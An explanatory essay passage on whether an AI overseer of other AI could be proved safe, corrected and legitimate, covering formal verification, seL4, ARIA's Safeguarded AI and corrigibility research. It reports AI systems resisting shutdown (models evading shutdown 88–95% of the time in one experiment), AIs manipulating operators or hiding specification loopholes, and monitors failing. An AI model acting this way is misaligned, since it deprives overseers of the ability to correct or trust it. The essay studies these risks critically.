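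Where the assumptions hold, they also cause trouble for an overseer. It would have a reason not to create a stronger successor or stronger deputies, even as its rivals caught up, because a more intelligent AI might not share its goals. For the same reason, it might put off Goertzel's handover to an AI more intelligent than the Nanny. The Nanny's builders would need to make the instruction to hand over outweigh all its other goals, and they would have to get this right up to 200 years before anyone could see whether it worked.

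## Decide what could be proved about it

Testing can't give builders enough confidence to launch an overseer AI that nobody could stop. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day of its release.

They want developers of high-risk systems to supply a mathematical guarantee, and their co-authors include Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. Guaranteed safe AI, their name for this family of approaches, has three parts:

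- a specification, which states precisely what the system must or must not do
- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification if the world model is accurate, or at least puts an upper limit on the chance that it doesn't.

*Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) also calls for chips, robots and laboratory machines that physically can't run a program without a proof. Together, the two papers give an overseer's builders six jobs: write the specification, model the world, build the system, find a proof, check the proof, and make sure the hardware runs only programs whose proofs passed the check.

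### Two specifications side by side

The builders might want to prove either of these sentences:

- This chip runs no program without a valid certificate.
- This system never harms humanity.

A certificate is a file containing a proof that a program obeys certain rules. The first sentence then becomes:

for every program *p* and time *t*, if the chip runs *p* at *t*, the checker accepted *p*'s certificate before *t*

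Engineers can define every term in this. "Runs" means the processor carries out an instruction from the memory that holds *p*. "Accepted" means one particular checking program output "yes".

The rule is still easy to get wrong. If a program can change itself after the check, the chip may end up running instructions that nobody checked. Neural networks create a bigger gap. A trained network is a file of numbers, which the chip treats as data, not as a program. A certified program that multiplies lists of numbers could therefore run any AI model, including a dangerous one, without breaking the rule. The certificate would have to cover those numbers too. But because the rule's terms are exact, a careful reader can find such gaps and close them.

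The second sentence can't be proved as written because "harm" has no formal definition, even though the sentence seems to have the same form as the first: for every action the system takes, that action does not harm humanity.

| What the statement needs | The chip | Harm to humanity |
|---|---|---|
| Things it covers | One chip, its programs and their certificates | Everyone alive, and perhaps future people |
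| Forbidden event | Running an instruction from an unaccepted program | Making people worse off |
| Comparison | None | What would have happened otherwise |
| Test for a violation | Inspect the chip's state | No agreed test |

Suppose the builders define harm as causing someone's death. The overseer cuts off the electricity to a data centre that is training a dangerous AI, a nearby hospital loses its records, and a patient dies. Without the power cut, the AI might have killed thousands. If the definition counts each death separately, the overseer broke the rule, and it could hardly ever act, because almost any large action leads to somebody's death. If the definition counts only total deaths, the overseer may sacrifice anyone whenever that lowers the total. Mathematicians could write down either version, but few people would agree that either is what they meant by harm.

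The word "never" is also a problem because every action has some tiny chance of killing someone. A usable specification needs a limit, such as one chance in a million per year, and somebody has to choose it.

The builders could instead pick something measurable that usually accompanies harm, such as the number of people in hospital with injuries. A system told to keep that number low could close the hospitals. Dalrymple and colleagues warn that such measures can work well in normal situations but fail once a system optimises for them, a problem known as Goodhart's law. A system that plans better is more likely to find ways to satisfy the measure without doing what people wanted.

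They also consider forbidding anything the system itself believes to be harmful. This avoids having to define harm, but the verifier would then need a reliable way to read beliefs out of a neural network, and nobody has one. The system's idea of harm might also differ from ours.

Proving that an overseer is "value-aligned" is harder still. Harm has some clear cases, since almost everyone agrees that poisoning a city's water is harmful. Values also include trade-offs that people disagree about. Suppose one citizen ranks three policies A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A and a third ranks them C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. The rule "do what the majority prefers" therefore doesn't select a policy, even though we know exactly what all three people want.

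Alignment also concerns a system's goals, so the builders would need to formally describe both those goals and what people want. The highest level on Dalrymple and colleagues' scale of specifications "completely encodes all things that humans might want, in all contexts". Tegmark and Omohundro suggest that the top rules in their scheme might encode basic human values, but they don't offer a formula.

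A proof also can't show whether the builders chose the right specification. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities discussed by more than 100 conference participants, distinguishes verification, which checks whether a system was built correctly, from validation, which checks whether it was the right system to build. When a company announces that it has verified an AI system, it's worth asking to see the exact statement it proved.

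### Modelling the world

The chip's specification needs a model of its circuits and of what an attacker can do to them, which is difficult but manageable to build. Chip makers already prove some parts of their designs correct, such as the division circuit, though they still rely on simulation for larger designs. One obstacle is that many manufacturers describe what a processor's instructions do only in ordinary prose, in documents hundreds of pages long. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from a British research funding agency, notes that ambiguities in these descriptions are discovered when two chips behave differently.

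A proof that the system won't harm humanity would need a model of everything through which the system could hurt people. Even perfect knowledge of the laws of physics wouldn't be enough, because whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that nobody can derive from those laws alone.

People are the hardest part to model. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that a highly accurate model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence. They suggest instead specifying a range of things people might do and proving the system safe for all of them.

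This works well for a robot arm in a factory. Suppose people move at most 2 metres a second and the arm takes half a second to stop. If the arm starts braking whenever someone comes within 1 metre of the area it can reach, we can prove without any psychology that it will never hit anyone, ignoring any delay in its sensors.

It works badly for an overseer of the whole world. If the model allows people to do anything physically possible, some government might start a nuclear war in response to a power cut, or even if the overseer did nothing, so no course of action could be proved safe. To get a proof, the builders have to assume that people won't do certain things, and the guarantee holds only if those assumptions are true.

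Andrew Dickson objects more broadly in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of symbolic rules. Even with such rules, he argues, engineers couldn't measure the starting conditions accurately enough to derive strong guarantees. Dalrymple and colleagues have three replies to the claim that the world is too complex.

The model can include its own uncertainty. If the chance that the model goes wrong is at most *ε* at each step, a proof guarantees safety over *n* steps with probability at least (1 − *ε*)^*n*. Suppose a system makes one decision a second and *ε* is one in a million. The guaranteed probability of safety is then about 92% over a day and practically zero over a year. The system might still behave safely all year, but the proof would no longer be a good reason to expect that it will.

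They also argue that an AI system can be dangerous only if it can carry out complicated plans reliably, which requires the world to be predictable. If an AI can predict the world that well, they say, a model accurate enough for a proof must be possible. This reply is weaker than it looks, because a bank robber has to predict only one route to the vault, whereas someone proving that nobody can rob the bank has to cover every route.

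Finally, they reply that every approach to safety depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. This is true, and it lets outsiders challenge the assumptions, but stating them doesn't make them more accurate.

Some disagreements about what is provable come from confusing an easy specification with a hard one that resembles it. Dalrymple and colleagues count a DNA-making machine that provably can't produce certain pathogens among the easier goals. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds argues that the biology in such proposals would take something like a thousand years of progress. Both can be right, because the difficulty depends on the specification. A machine can refuse every sequence on a fixed list just by comparing strings of letters, but it would need a model of the human body to refuse every sequence that could hurt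 someone.

### Building something provable

Tegmark and Omohundro expect that powerful systems with proofs will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models appear too messy to verify. They would still use neural networks to discover knowledge and methods, then turn these into ordinary code. In their view, neural networks are better than other software at learning, but have no special advantage at carrying out a known method.

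An AI could write the code directly, or a second AI could study a trained network and extract the method it learned. In *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark describes a small success with the second approach. An automated tool examined a network that had learned to add numbers and wrote a Python program that did the same. The researchers proved that this program adds all numbers correctly, including those the network never saw in training.

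Nobody knows whether there is a short, exact method for recognising a dangerous research plan, as there is for addition. Programmers spent decades trying to write expert judgement as explicit rules, and neural networks then did better on many of the same tasks. Tegmark and Omohundro also concede that an AI may need roughly human-level general intelligence before it can turn all its own knowledge into code, in which case the method might arrive too late to make AI safe. Hatfield-Dodds adds that verified software wouldn't be competitive as a replacement for general AI, so companies would have a strong reason to keep building unverified AI.

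In Dalrymple and colleagues' approach, a verifier can check each action the network proposes and block any that lacks a proof, so the network doesn't have to be replaced. An advantage is that a world model can be much simpler than the system that acts in it. The rules of chess, for example, fit on a page, which is far too short for a strong chess program.

An overseer built this way might propose cutting power to a data centre and supply a proof that doing so meets its specification. The network itself could be messy, because the proof could be checked separately. But the proof would have to cover how governments and companies respond to the power cut, which again requires modelling people. The builders would also need a safe fallback for when the overseer produces no proof. A self-driving car can't safely switch off on a motorway, and an overseer that did nothing might leave a dangerous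 project running.

### What a real proof took

The best example of what a proof can achieve is seL4, a small kernel, which is the core of an operating system that controls which programs can use which memory and devices. In 2009, seL4's developers completed a machine-checked proof that its code does exactly what its specification describes.

Later proofs, which apply only to some versions of the kernel, also show that the machine code matches the code the programmers wrote, and that no program can change another's data, read its secrets or interfere with its access to resources without permission. According to the seL4 project, the verified code is about 10,000 lines long, and in more than 15 years of use nobody has found a mistake in it of the kind the first proof rules out.

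The kernel took about two person-years to design and write. The proof took about 20, nine of which went into tools and methods that other projects could reuse. ARIA gives a higher figure, 27 person-years for 9,300 lines. At that rate, a million lines would take about 2,900 person-years, even if the effort grew only in proportion to the code.

The verification also found 144 defects in the kernel's code, many of them simple typing errors. Student projects and an attempt to adapt the kernel to another type of processor had found 16 others before verification began in earnest.

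seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what the developers took for granted. They left out about 340 lines of low-level code on one type of processor, and about 1,200 lines that start the kernel up. The proof holds only if the hardware works, nobody has tampered with it, and no other device overwrites the kernel's memory. The proof about secrets doesn't cover what a program can learn by timing how long things take. Over the same 15 years, people did find small defects in every kind of code the proof left out. The seL4 developers therefore advise people who doubt the result to worry about the assumptions more than the proof.

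The builders of an overseer could use a kernel like this to keep an AI model inside its own compartment. As long as the assumptions hold, they would know that the model can't read the neighbouring program's memory, but they would have learned nothing about whether it might persuade an operator to copy the data for it.

They would also have to repeat some of the work whenever they changed the software. One change to seL4 that affected less than 5% of the code took about a person-year to re-verify, because it invalidated many facts that the rest of the proof depended on. An overseer that needed frequent improvements to stay ahead of its rivals would need new proofs just as often.

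### What AI has made easier

AI has made proofs much easier to find, as its recent solutions to famous mathematical problems show, partly because it can break a long search into shorter ones. If a proof is one of 2^40 candidates, there are about a trillion to try. Guessing the right halfway point replaces that search with two searches of 2^20 candidates each, or about two million in total.

ARIA cites a 2025 test in which models received 12,504 specifications and had to write a program for each and prove it correct. They succeeded on 82% of the tasks in one programming language, 44% in a second and 27% in a third. *From Patching Bugs to Proving Them Gone* (Ammann, 2026) describes a more practical case, in which a team used general-purpose AI to rewrite zlib, a compression library found in nearly every computer, and proved that decompressing a compressed file always gives back the original.

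In the 2025 test, the models started from finished specifications. The specification "Decompressing gives back the original" is also very short. Ammann says getting the specification and assumptions right for a real system "remains genuinely hard".

AI can also help write the specification, but less safely, because no program can check whether a specification matches what people meant. A small program can check a proof and reject a bad one, even if an untrustworthy AI wrote it. The checker for one proof language, Metamath, is only about 300 lines of Python. This is why Tegmark and Omohundro would let AI write the code and the proof, but not the checker.

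Dalrymple and colleagues suggest having AI systems criticise specifications and produce cases where two specifications disagree. The hospital patient is such a case for the two definitions of harm. This could reveal many honest mistakes, but an AI could deliberately protect a loophole by leaving out the example that would expose it. When people say that AI has solved formal verification, it therefore matters whether the AI found the proof, wrote the specification or did both.

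### Making the hardware obey

A proof about a program is useful only if the machine runs that program. In 1998 the computer scientist George Necula proposed proof-carrying code, in which the sender attaches a proof to a program. The receiver's computer checks the proof before running the program, so the receiver doesn't have to trust the sender.

Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to the physical world. Provably compliant hardware, such as a chip that refuses any program without a valid proof, would be built to meet a formal specification. A provable contract is secure hardware that lets a device act only when certain formal conditions hold. For example, a drone might need a signed flight permit before its motors start. They also propose meta-contracts, which set the rules for changing other contracts, such as who has to vote for a change.

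One example of the proposal involves terrorists who want to use AI to release a virus. The AI that designs molecules, the chips that run it, the machine that makes the DNA and the drones that spread the virus would each work only with a proof of safety. The terrorists would have to get past every barrier, but they could do that without breaking any proof if they found an unprotected version of each machine. The scheme therefore depends on how widely countries adopt it and on what happens to old equipment.

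The protected machines also have to withstand physical attacks. Tegmark and Omohundro suggest sensors that detect tampering and erase the machine's secret keys, without which it can't work. They would like a proof that the sensors detect every physically possible attack, but they list this among the unsolved problems. An attacker could also set off the sensors on purpose to disable an overseer that depended on such machines.

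### Where the work stands

Song and colleagues wrote in 2025 that the science of building trustworthy AI "does not fully cover all risks". The history of Safeguarded AI, a British programme that set out to apply the guaranteed safe approach, suggests that the most ambitious version of that approach is still far off.

The programme comes from the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which published the original plan under David Dalrymple in early 2024. The programme aimed to show that AI could do valuable work in fields such as energy and medicine under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should act only through a "gatekeeper" that verifies what the AI does.

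In November 2025, ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* explained why the agency had cancelled an £18 million plan to develop specialised AI for the programme. Ordinary models were improving so quickly that Dalrymple expected them to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. Ammann, who now directs the programme, added in its revised plan, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. She has moved the programme's focus to making society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

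The programme has £59 million in total and runs until late 2027. ARIA's current *Safeguarded AI* page lists eight new projects that share £22 million and will test whether AI can help prove real software and hardware secure. In its call for these projects, ARIA planned eight-week rounds, with six weeks to build and verify something, one week for an independent team to attack it, and one to review the results. The rounds include an attack because a verified program can still fail if its specification is incomplete or its designers overlooked a kind of attack.

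The change of course is sensible, but it makes the programme less direct evidence about an overseer AI. If all eight projects succeed, people will have better-protected software and perhaps better containers for AI agents, but they still won't have a specification for an AI that governs other AI.

Better-protected software would be useful. ARIA reports that one AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, found 22 security flaws in the Firefox browser in two weeks, and that Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity. Another model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that let an attacker crash any machine running it just by connecting to it. Defenders have to secure every entry point because an attacker needs only one working chain of flaws. If the unproved software beneath an overseer contained such a chain, an attacker might be able to alter the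 overseer without contradicting any theorem about it.

Verified code would not stop every attack either. ARIA estimates that only 30% to 40% of the cost of cyberattacks comes from attacks on code alone. Most of the rest involves things like tricking employees or compromising suppliers, which a proof about a program doesn't cover.

### Which parts of an overseer could have a proof

An overseer has to detect dangerous projects, judge them and stop them. People could write specifications today for parts of the detecting and stopping. To help with detection, a chip could report which certified programs it has run, with a signature that nobody can forge without its secret key. To help with stopping, a provable contract could control a data centre's power switch, so that the switch cuts the power only with two separate approvals and restores it after 72 hours unless both are renewed.

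Judging has no such specification. The builders could prove that the overseer never cuts off a data centre for more than 72 hours without fresh approval, but not that it chooses the right data centre. They could make up for this by limiting its powers, since a system that can do only a few things is easier to prove harmless. But a Gatekeeper like the one Tegmark imagined, which has to defeat every attempt to build a rival, couldn't do its job with so few powers. Builders could prove less before launch about an overseer that has more to do, so people would have a greater need for some way to correct it afterwards.

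## Decide who could correct it and by what right

Suppose an overseer AI has run for ten years. It has stopped several dangerous projects, and its aims roughly match what its builders intended. Then it starts closing university laboratories that almost everyone considers harmless. Could anyone stop it? If not, would it have any right to continue?

An overseer would need to be both correctable and legitimate, and it is easy to mistake one for the other. A burglar who leaves when the owner tells him to is correctable, though he never had a right to be in the house, whereas a president who refuses to leave after losing an election once had a right to govern but can't be corrected by anyone.

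### A superintelligence with a limited mandate

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, asks whether a superintelligence could legitimately hold even a limited public office. The paper is a preprint by a single author who heads an institute on this subject, so its verdicts are one person's judgements. He calls the office "bounded superintelligent authority" and gives it five conditions:

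1. An AI system far more capable than any person or human institution, across many of the tasks that matter for governing, has a defined role in government.
2. A constitution limits it to a stated domain, such as monitoring existential risks or checking that countries keep a treaty.
3. National, regional and local governments keep full authority over everything else.
4. Human institutions can constrain, suspend, replace or dissolve it.
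5. Its mandate ends unless people periodically renew it.

This is much milder than Goertzel's AI Nanny, which would run robots all over the world and abolish scarcity. Rost even assumes that the system tries to do its job. He then applies six tests, trying each one first on an existing institution.

| Test | What it asks | Existing institution | Rost's verdict on the superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
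| Legitimacy | Could citizens accept the reasons for its decisions? | A program that advises judges on sentencing | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Accountability | Can others see what it does, demand reasons and impose consequences? | Central banks | Failure that technical progress might fix |
| Corrigibility | Can people correct it or shut it down? | Roman dictators | Failure that technical progress might fix |
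| Non-domination | Can the governed effectively contest its power? | The European Commission | Structural failure that needs new political theory |
| Subsidiarity | Does it act only where lower levels of government can't? | National parliaments' checks on EU laws | Structural failure that better design might fix |
| Resilience | Can the rest of government cope if it breaks down? | Financial regulation after 2008 | Structural failure that better design might fix |

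A structural failure persists however engineers build the system, as long as the system meets the definition. Rost leaves corrigibility out of the four because he thinks engineers might still achieve it, though he calls this classification contested.

The subsidiarity failure shows how a limited mandate can grow without anyone breaking a rule. Legislatures might see the overseer doing its job well and vote to give it more jobs. In a crisis, it might exceed its mandate with good results, and people would approve afterwards. The boundaries of its domain are also vague. An overseer with authority over dangerous AI has a reason to supervise chip factories, then the power stations that supply them.

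The European Union's safeguard against this kind of growth is weak. If national parliaments with a third of the votes object that the subject of a proposed law should be left to individual countries, the European Commission must review the proposal but may keep it. Twelve parliaments objected in 2012 to a proposal on collective action by workers. The Commission withdrew it, but said it did so because the proposal lacked support among governments.

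### Central bankers and dictators

Politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy before an election, so many countries leave interest rates to a central bank. Legislators usually know less about monetary policy than the bankers, but they can still judge the results. If the inflation target is 2% and prices have risen 9%, anyone can see that the bank missed it.

Rost describes three checks on the bankers. They publish minutes, they have to answer legislators' questions, and politicians choose their successors. If the minutes are vague, legislators can still question the governor, and if the answers are poor, politicians can appoint somebody else.

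An overseer's results would be much harder to judge, because it succeeds when a disaster doesn't happen. If it closes forty laboratories in ten years and there is no catastrophe, it may have prevented one, or all forty may have been harmless. To find out, legislators would have to assess the closed projects themselves, and they created the overseer because they couldn't do that. Rost adds that the overseer could predict and influence the measures people would use to judge it.

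The Roman dictator is the closest historical precedent for a powerful agent that accepts correction. In an emergency, the Senate could give one man almost unlimited authority for up to six months to preserve the constitution, but not change it. In the traditional story, Cincinnatus became dictator in 458 BC, ended a military crisis within sixteen days and resigned at once.

Rost puts more weight on Cincinnatus's circumstances than on his character, which people tell this story to praise. Cincinnatus was only somewhat more capable than his fellow Romans. They expected him to step down, and he would have suffered for refusing.

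Those conditions weakened under later dictators. Sulla took Rome with his own army and became dictator in 82 BC with no time limit. He eventually resigned, although nobody could have made him. Julius Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC and showed no sign of resigning, so a group of senators stabbed him to death. Without outside enforcement, whether a dictator stepped down depended on what he wanted. A superintelligence might also want to step down, but if it didn't, people might have no way to remove it by force, as the senators removed Caesar.

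### Why the checks fail together

Suppose a court, a parliament and the press each miss one serious abuse of power in ten. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss only one abuse in 1,000. But if they all miss the same abuses, because nobody can understand what the overseer did in those cases, then all three miss one in ten, and three checks are no better than one.

Rost's main finding is that people must be able to judge an overseer independently. Citizens can accept its reasons only if they can follow them, legislators can hold it to account only if they can evaluate its performance, and people can contest its decisions only if they can tell which ones are wrong. Rost calls the underlying condition "cognitive comparability", a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those they govern. Political theorists had no reason to mention it, because every government so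 far has consisted of humans.

One objection is that the tests were bound to produce this result. Rost took them largely from democratic theory, which requires citizens to understand and challenge their rulers, and then applied them to something he had defined as beyond human understanding. He replies first that the tests give varied results for existing institutions, since central banks largely pass the accountability test while the sentencing program partly fails the legitimacy test. Second, where the superintelligence fails, he asks whether the fault lies with the AI or with a theory developed without such a case in mind.

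These replies show that the tests aren't biased against every institution, but a narrower problem remains. Rost calls a capability gap "radical" from the point where people can no longer judge the AI well enough to keep the checks working, so the checks fail by definition when the gap is radical. The important question is whether a particular overseer would be past that point, and the answer can differ from one decision to the next. For example, people can check whether the overseer kept to a time limit far more easily than whether it closed the right laboratory. Rost himself suggests confining such a system to areas where people can assess the outcomes.

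### Accepting limits it could overcome

In *Corrigibility* (2015), Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues set out what makes an AI system corrigible. It should let its programmers change it or switch it off, and it should not deceive or manipulate them. It should also tend to repair its off switch if the switch breaks, and make sure people can still correct it as it develops. Soares and colleagues found no proposal that met all these requirements.

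*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) points out that corrigibility is attractive because it is a much smaller target than the whole of human morality. If people could fix the system's mistakes later, they wouldn't have to agree before launch on what is good. But a corrigible superintelligence would accept limits that it could overcome, which Rost finds paradoxical. He considers four ways this might come about.

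The system might be too weak to escape its limits. Rost dismisses this possibility a little too quickly, on the grounds that the system is by definition far more capable than people. A system could be brilliant at judging research projects and still have access only to a text channel. However, an overseer that also has to stop projects needs more access than that.

Its builders might design it so that it can't escape. Nobody has demonstrated such a design for a superintelligence, and the proofs people can write before launch don't cover everything it might do.

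The AI might want to accept correction. Rost says this only restates the alignment problem. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Britain's AI Security Institute wrote to the prime minister in November 2026 that there are "no known methods" for ensuring that a model consistently acts as its developers intend.

Finally, it might work out that keeping people's trust helps it govern well, a possibility Rost leaves open. But a system that defers to people because it needs their trust loses its reason to defer once it can manage without their trust.

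### Would it have a reason to defer?

Researchers have tried to define an AI's wish to accept correction more precisely. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that an AI that is trying to help people but is unsure what they want can have a reason to let them switch it off.

Suppose an overseer is considering closing a laboratory. It thinks there is an 80% chance that this would do 10 units of good and a 20% chance that it would do 30 units of harm. If it acts alone, the average result is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 30, or 2 units of good. If it first asks people who always judge correctly, they will allow the closure only when it does good, so the average rises to 0.8 × 10, or 8 units. Asking is still better as long as the people are wrong less than about 43% of the time.

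Suppose the overseer has learned more and is now 99% sure that the closure would do good. Acting alone is worth 9.6 units, and asking people who are never wrong is worth 9.9. Asking is now better only if people are wrong less than about 3% of the time. The more the overseer knows, the more reliable people have to be for it to have a reason to let them stop it.

Later papers confirm that this weakness is general. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) proves that when people are imperfectly rational, an AI will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024) proves that a fully informed AI never needs to defer, and warns that simple remedies, such as giving people more information, may backfire.

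*Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) raises the more basic objection that the original result applies only to an AI that is already trying to do what people want. It proposes a way to modify any goal so that an AI pursuing it accepts shutdown. This would help builders who aren't sure they chose the right goal, but they would still have to train a neural network to pursue the modified goal.

The philosopher David Thorstad doubts that AI systems would usually resist being shut down. In *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026), he gives the example of his dog, which picks up something disgusting on a walk and wants to eat it, but also wants to obey and drops it when told to. Similarly, an AI might prefer to keep running but take an urgent request to stop as a sign that something is badly wrong.

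Thorstad also finds the experimental evidence of resistance weak. Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown 88% to 95% of the time. When the instructions told them to allow the shutdown, the rate fell to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a follow-up, researchers at Google DeepMind eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining exactly how to comply. Much of the resistance may therefore have come from unclear instructions.

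An overseer is a harder case than a model doing maths problems because it has a better reason to resist shutdown. If it shuts down, the projects it was holding back can resume, and the people behind them would be the first to ask it to stop. It has to defy attackers and obey the people responsible for it, so it must tell them apart. If it is too sure of itself, it could mistake its legitimate critics for attackers.

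Other designs try to avoid this by changing how the AI regards shutdown, but they have their own problems. Builders could compensate the AI for whatever it loses by being switched off, so that it is indifferent to shutdown, but then it also has no reason to keep the switch working. Or they could train it to have no preference between a long run and a short one, as Carissa Cullen and colleagues did with simple agents that collect coins on a grid. Thorstad points out that such an agent chooses at random between a short run and a longer one, even if the longer one would let it collect far more coins. An overseer like this might be as likely to let its power supply fail as to replace it.

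*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes giving an AI the goal of being shut down, so that if it escaped human control, it would switch itself off rather than harm anyone. The main objection is that it might manipulate people into shutting it down. The paper argues that this problem is not so serious, but an overseer that controlled electricity could very effectively frighten people into shutting it down.

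The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano offers a more hopeful theory. He argues that corrigibility may reinforce itself, because an AI that is mostly corrigible will help people correct its remaining flaws. If so, builders don't have to make it fully corrigible at the start. However, *The Veto Variable* (2026) notes that no result yet settles whether training produces such systems or ones that protect their own goals. Training that rewards deference could also produce a reward-seeker.

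### Being right and being in charge

Even an overseer that people could correct would need a right to govern. The philosopher David Estlund calls it the "expert/boss fallacy" to assume that knowing better gives someone authority. A surgeon may know much better than you whether you need an operation, but she still needs your consent.

The Wisconsin Supreme Court drew a similar line in *State v. Loomis* in 2016. It let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but didn't let the program determine the sentence. The company that made COMPAS kept its formula secret. Rost calls this kind of secrecy opacity, and disclosure could cure it. A superintelligence's reasoning might instead be incomprehensible, so that nobody could follow it even with complete access. He expects this because the system's advantage would come from thinking in ways that people can't.

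That doesn't always follow. An overseer might reach a decision in ways nobody can understand and still give reasons that anyone can assess, as AI systems have done with mathematical proofs. But people usually can't check whether a risk is worth taking in the way they check a proof.

Philip Pettit's theory of freedom creates a different problem. Pettit defines freedom as non-domination, meaning that nobody has uncontrolled power to interfere in your choices, whether or not they use it. A horse whose rider lets it wander where it likes isn't free, because the rider can pull the reins at any moment. By this standard, even a perfectly kind overseer takes away people's freedom if they have no effective way to contest its decisions. The usual remedy for domination is to replace the officials or narrow their powers. Rost points out that there are no officials to replace or powers to narrow when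 the domination comes from the capability gap itself.

In *Freedom, AI and God*, Luck (2024) replies that some domination may be worth accepting. Luck imagines a decadent future humanity that decides to destroy every alien civilisation that might threaten its luxury. A friendly superintelligence that could never act against human interests would let this happen, while one that could overrule people would prevent it. Luck concludes that people should want as much freedom as is compatible with someone stopping them for the right reasons. Most people accept that parents dominate their children in this sense.

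The example shows that having the most freedom isn't always best, but it works because the reader already knows that the superintelligence is right. People living under an overseer wouldn't know that about it. Courts and social workers can also take a child away from its parents, but nobody would have that kind of power over an overseer that can't be corrected. Luck is not particularly confident that a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of ruler.

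The best argument for the overseer is that its results might justify its authority. If it prevented human extinction, most of the people it saved would probably care more about being alive than about who had authorised it. In the legal philosopher Joseph Raz's more careful version, an authority is legitimate if obeying it helps you do what you already have good reason to do. You would need to understand its track record, but not its reasoning.

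Rost takes this defence seriously but thinks it leads to a regress. To judge the results, people need an independent measure of success. To know whether that measure captures what they care about, they need to understand how it relates to their values, and the superintelligence may be the only one that understands this.

The regress matters less for obvious outcomes, because people can tell without a superintelligence's help that a city has lost its water supply. But good results may justify an action without giving whoever took it permanent authority. A firefighter can break down your door without permission because the house is burning, but she leaves afterwards, and a court can decide whether there was really a fire.

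### Whose values it would enforce

An overseer has to decide how much risk is too much, and governments disagree about that. In September 2026, Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that he would resist attempts to restrict what he called "super intelligence". Hours later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the same assembly for a single set of global principles for advanced AI, as Hits Radio reported in *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments*. An overseer would have to either enforce Burnham's rules over the American president's objections or leave alone projects that Burnham might want to stop.

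A vote wouldn't settle the matter, because somebody has to choose who votes. With one vote per country, as in the UN General Assembly, countries with less than a tenth of the world's population could outvote the rest, while one vote per person would give India and China more than a third of the total. A company that built the overseer by itself might not hold a vote.

People would probably want to change the overseer's values later, whatever they were at the start. In 1900, New Zealand was the only self-governing country where women could vote in national elections. An overseer built that year to enforce what most governments thought right might have kept women in other countries from gaining the vote.

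This is a good reason to want a corrigible overseer rather than one with fixed values, but it makes the choice of who may correct the overseer even more important. If one government holds the off switch and the overseer obeys it perfectly, that government in effect rules the world. Sharing the switch can be safer, depending on the voting rule. Suppose eleven governments share it, and each has a 5% chance in a given year of wanting a shutdown for bad reasons. If any one of them can order a shutdown, the chance of a bad one is about 43% a year. If all eleven must agree, and each has a 5% chance of wrongly refusing, a justified shutdown will fail about 43% of the time.

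Requiring a majority of six reduces either risk to about six in a million if the governments make their mistakes independently. They might not, because an overseer that can persuade one government that shutting it down would be a disaster can probably persuade six.

### What Burnham and the Pope have said

Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November 2026 that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". The Prime Minister's Office published his proposals in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). He wants elected governments to shape the future of AI, and will use Britain's presidency of the G20 group of major economies to seek an agreement called the Manchester Compact. Under it, people should be able to tell when an AI system is going wrong and step in. Developers would have to be open about risks and report incidents quickly, and independent experts would check how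 they manage those risks. The public should be able to trust that AI is a force for good.

Pope Leo XIV had taken a similar position a month earlier, in an address to AI experts at the Vatican, *Partecipanti all'Incontro promosso dalla Pontificia Accademia per la Vita* (2026). He said that machines are tools, not persons, and that people must never delegate decisions about human life, freedom or the use of force to them. Those decisions must stay under effective, informed and responsible human control. In his view, many of the right ethical principles are already known, and the most urgent need is for institutions, especially international ones, to put them into practice. These institutions should provide remedies for harm and let people examine and challenge decisions about AI.

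Both men describe what ought to happen, which doesn't show that it can. Their principles would allow an AI that advises human inspectors, but not an AI overseer with the final say. Leo XIV's hardest requirement to meet is that control be informed, since a government that always acts on forecasts it can't understand is only nominally in control. Unless somebody finds a way around this, the requirement rules out having a superintelligence oversee other AI, even if a human signs every order.

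## Compare it with the alternatives

An overseer AI that nobody could correct, and that had no clear right to govern, might still be the least bad choice. There are four main alternatives: people could regulate AI with the help of AI tools, many AI systems could check one another, provable locks on chips could limit AI development with no AI in charge, or people could decide not to build superintelligence.

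### Human rules and AI tools

Regulators don't have to be better engineers than the people they regulate. In *The Hopium Wars* (2024), Max Tegmark proposes that governments treat AI like drugs and aircraft, which companies can sell only after meeting a safety standard. The most dangerous products have numerical standards. Jet engines, for example, have a failure rate below 0.0001% per hour. Tegmark wants a similar guarantee for any AI that can do nearly all human cognitive work. No company can give one now, so a company that wanted to sell such a system would first have to fund research on how to control it.

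AI could help the regulators. Tegmark uses the term "tool AI" for controllable systems that help people with specific goals. Inspectors could use such tools to search a company's code for hidden faults, or to compare its electricity use with the computing it reports. Voters could still replace the people in charge, which they couldn't do with an AI overseer.

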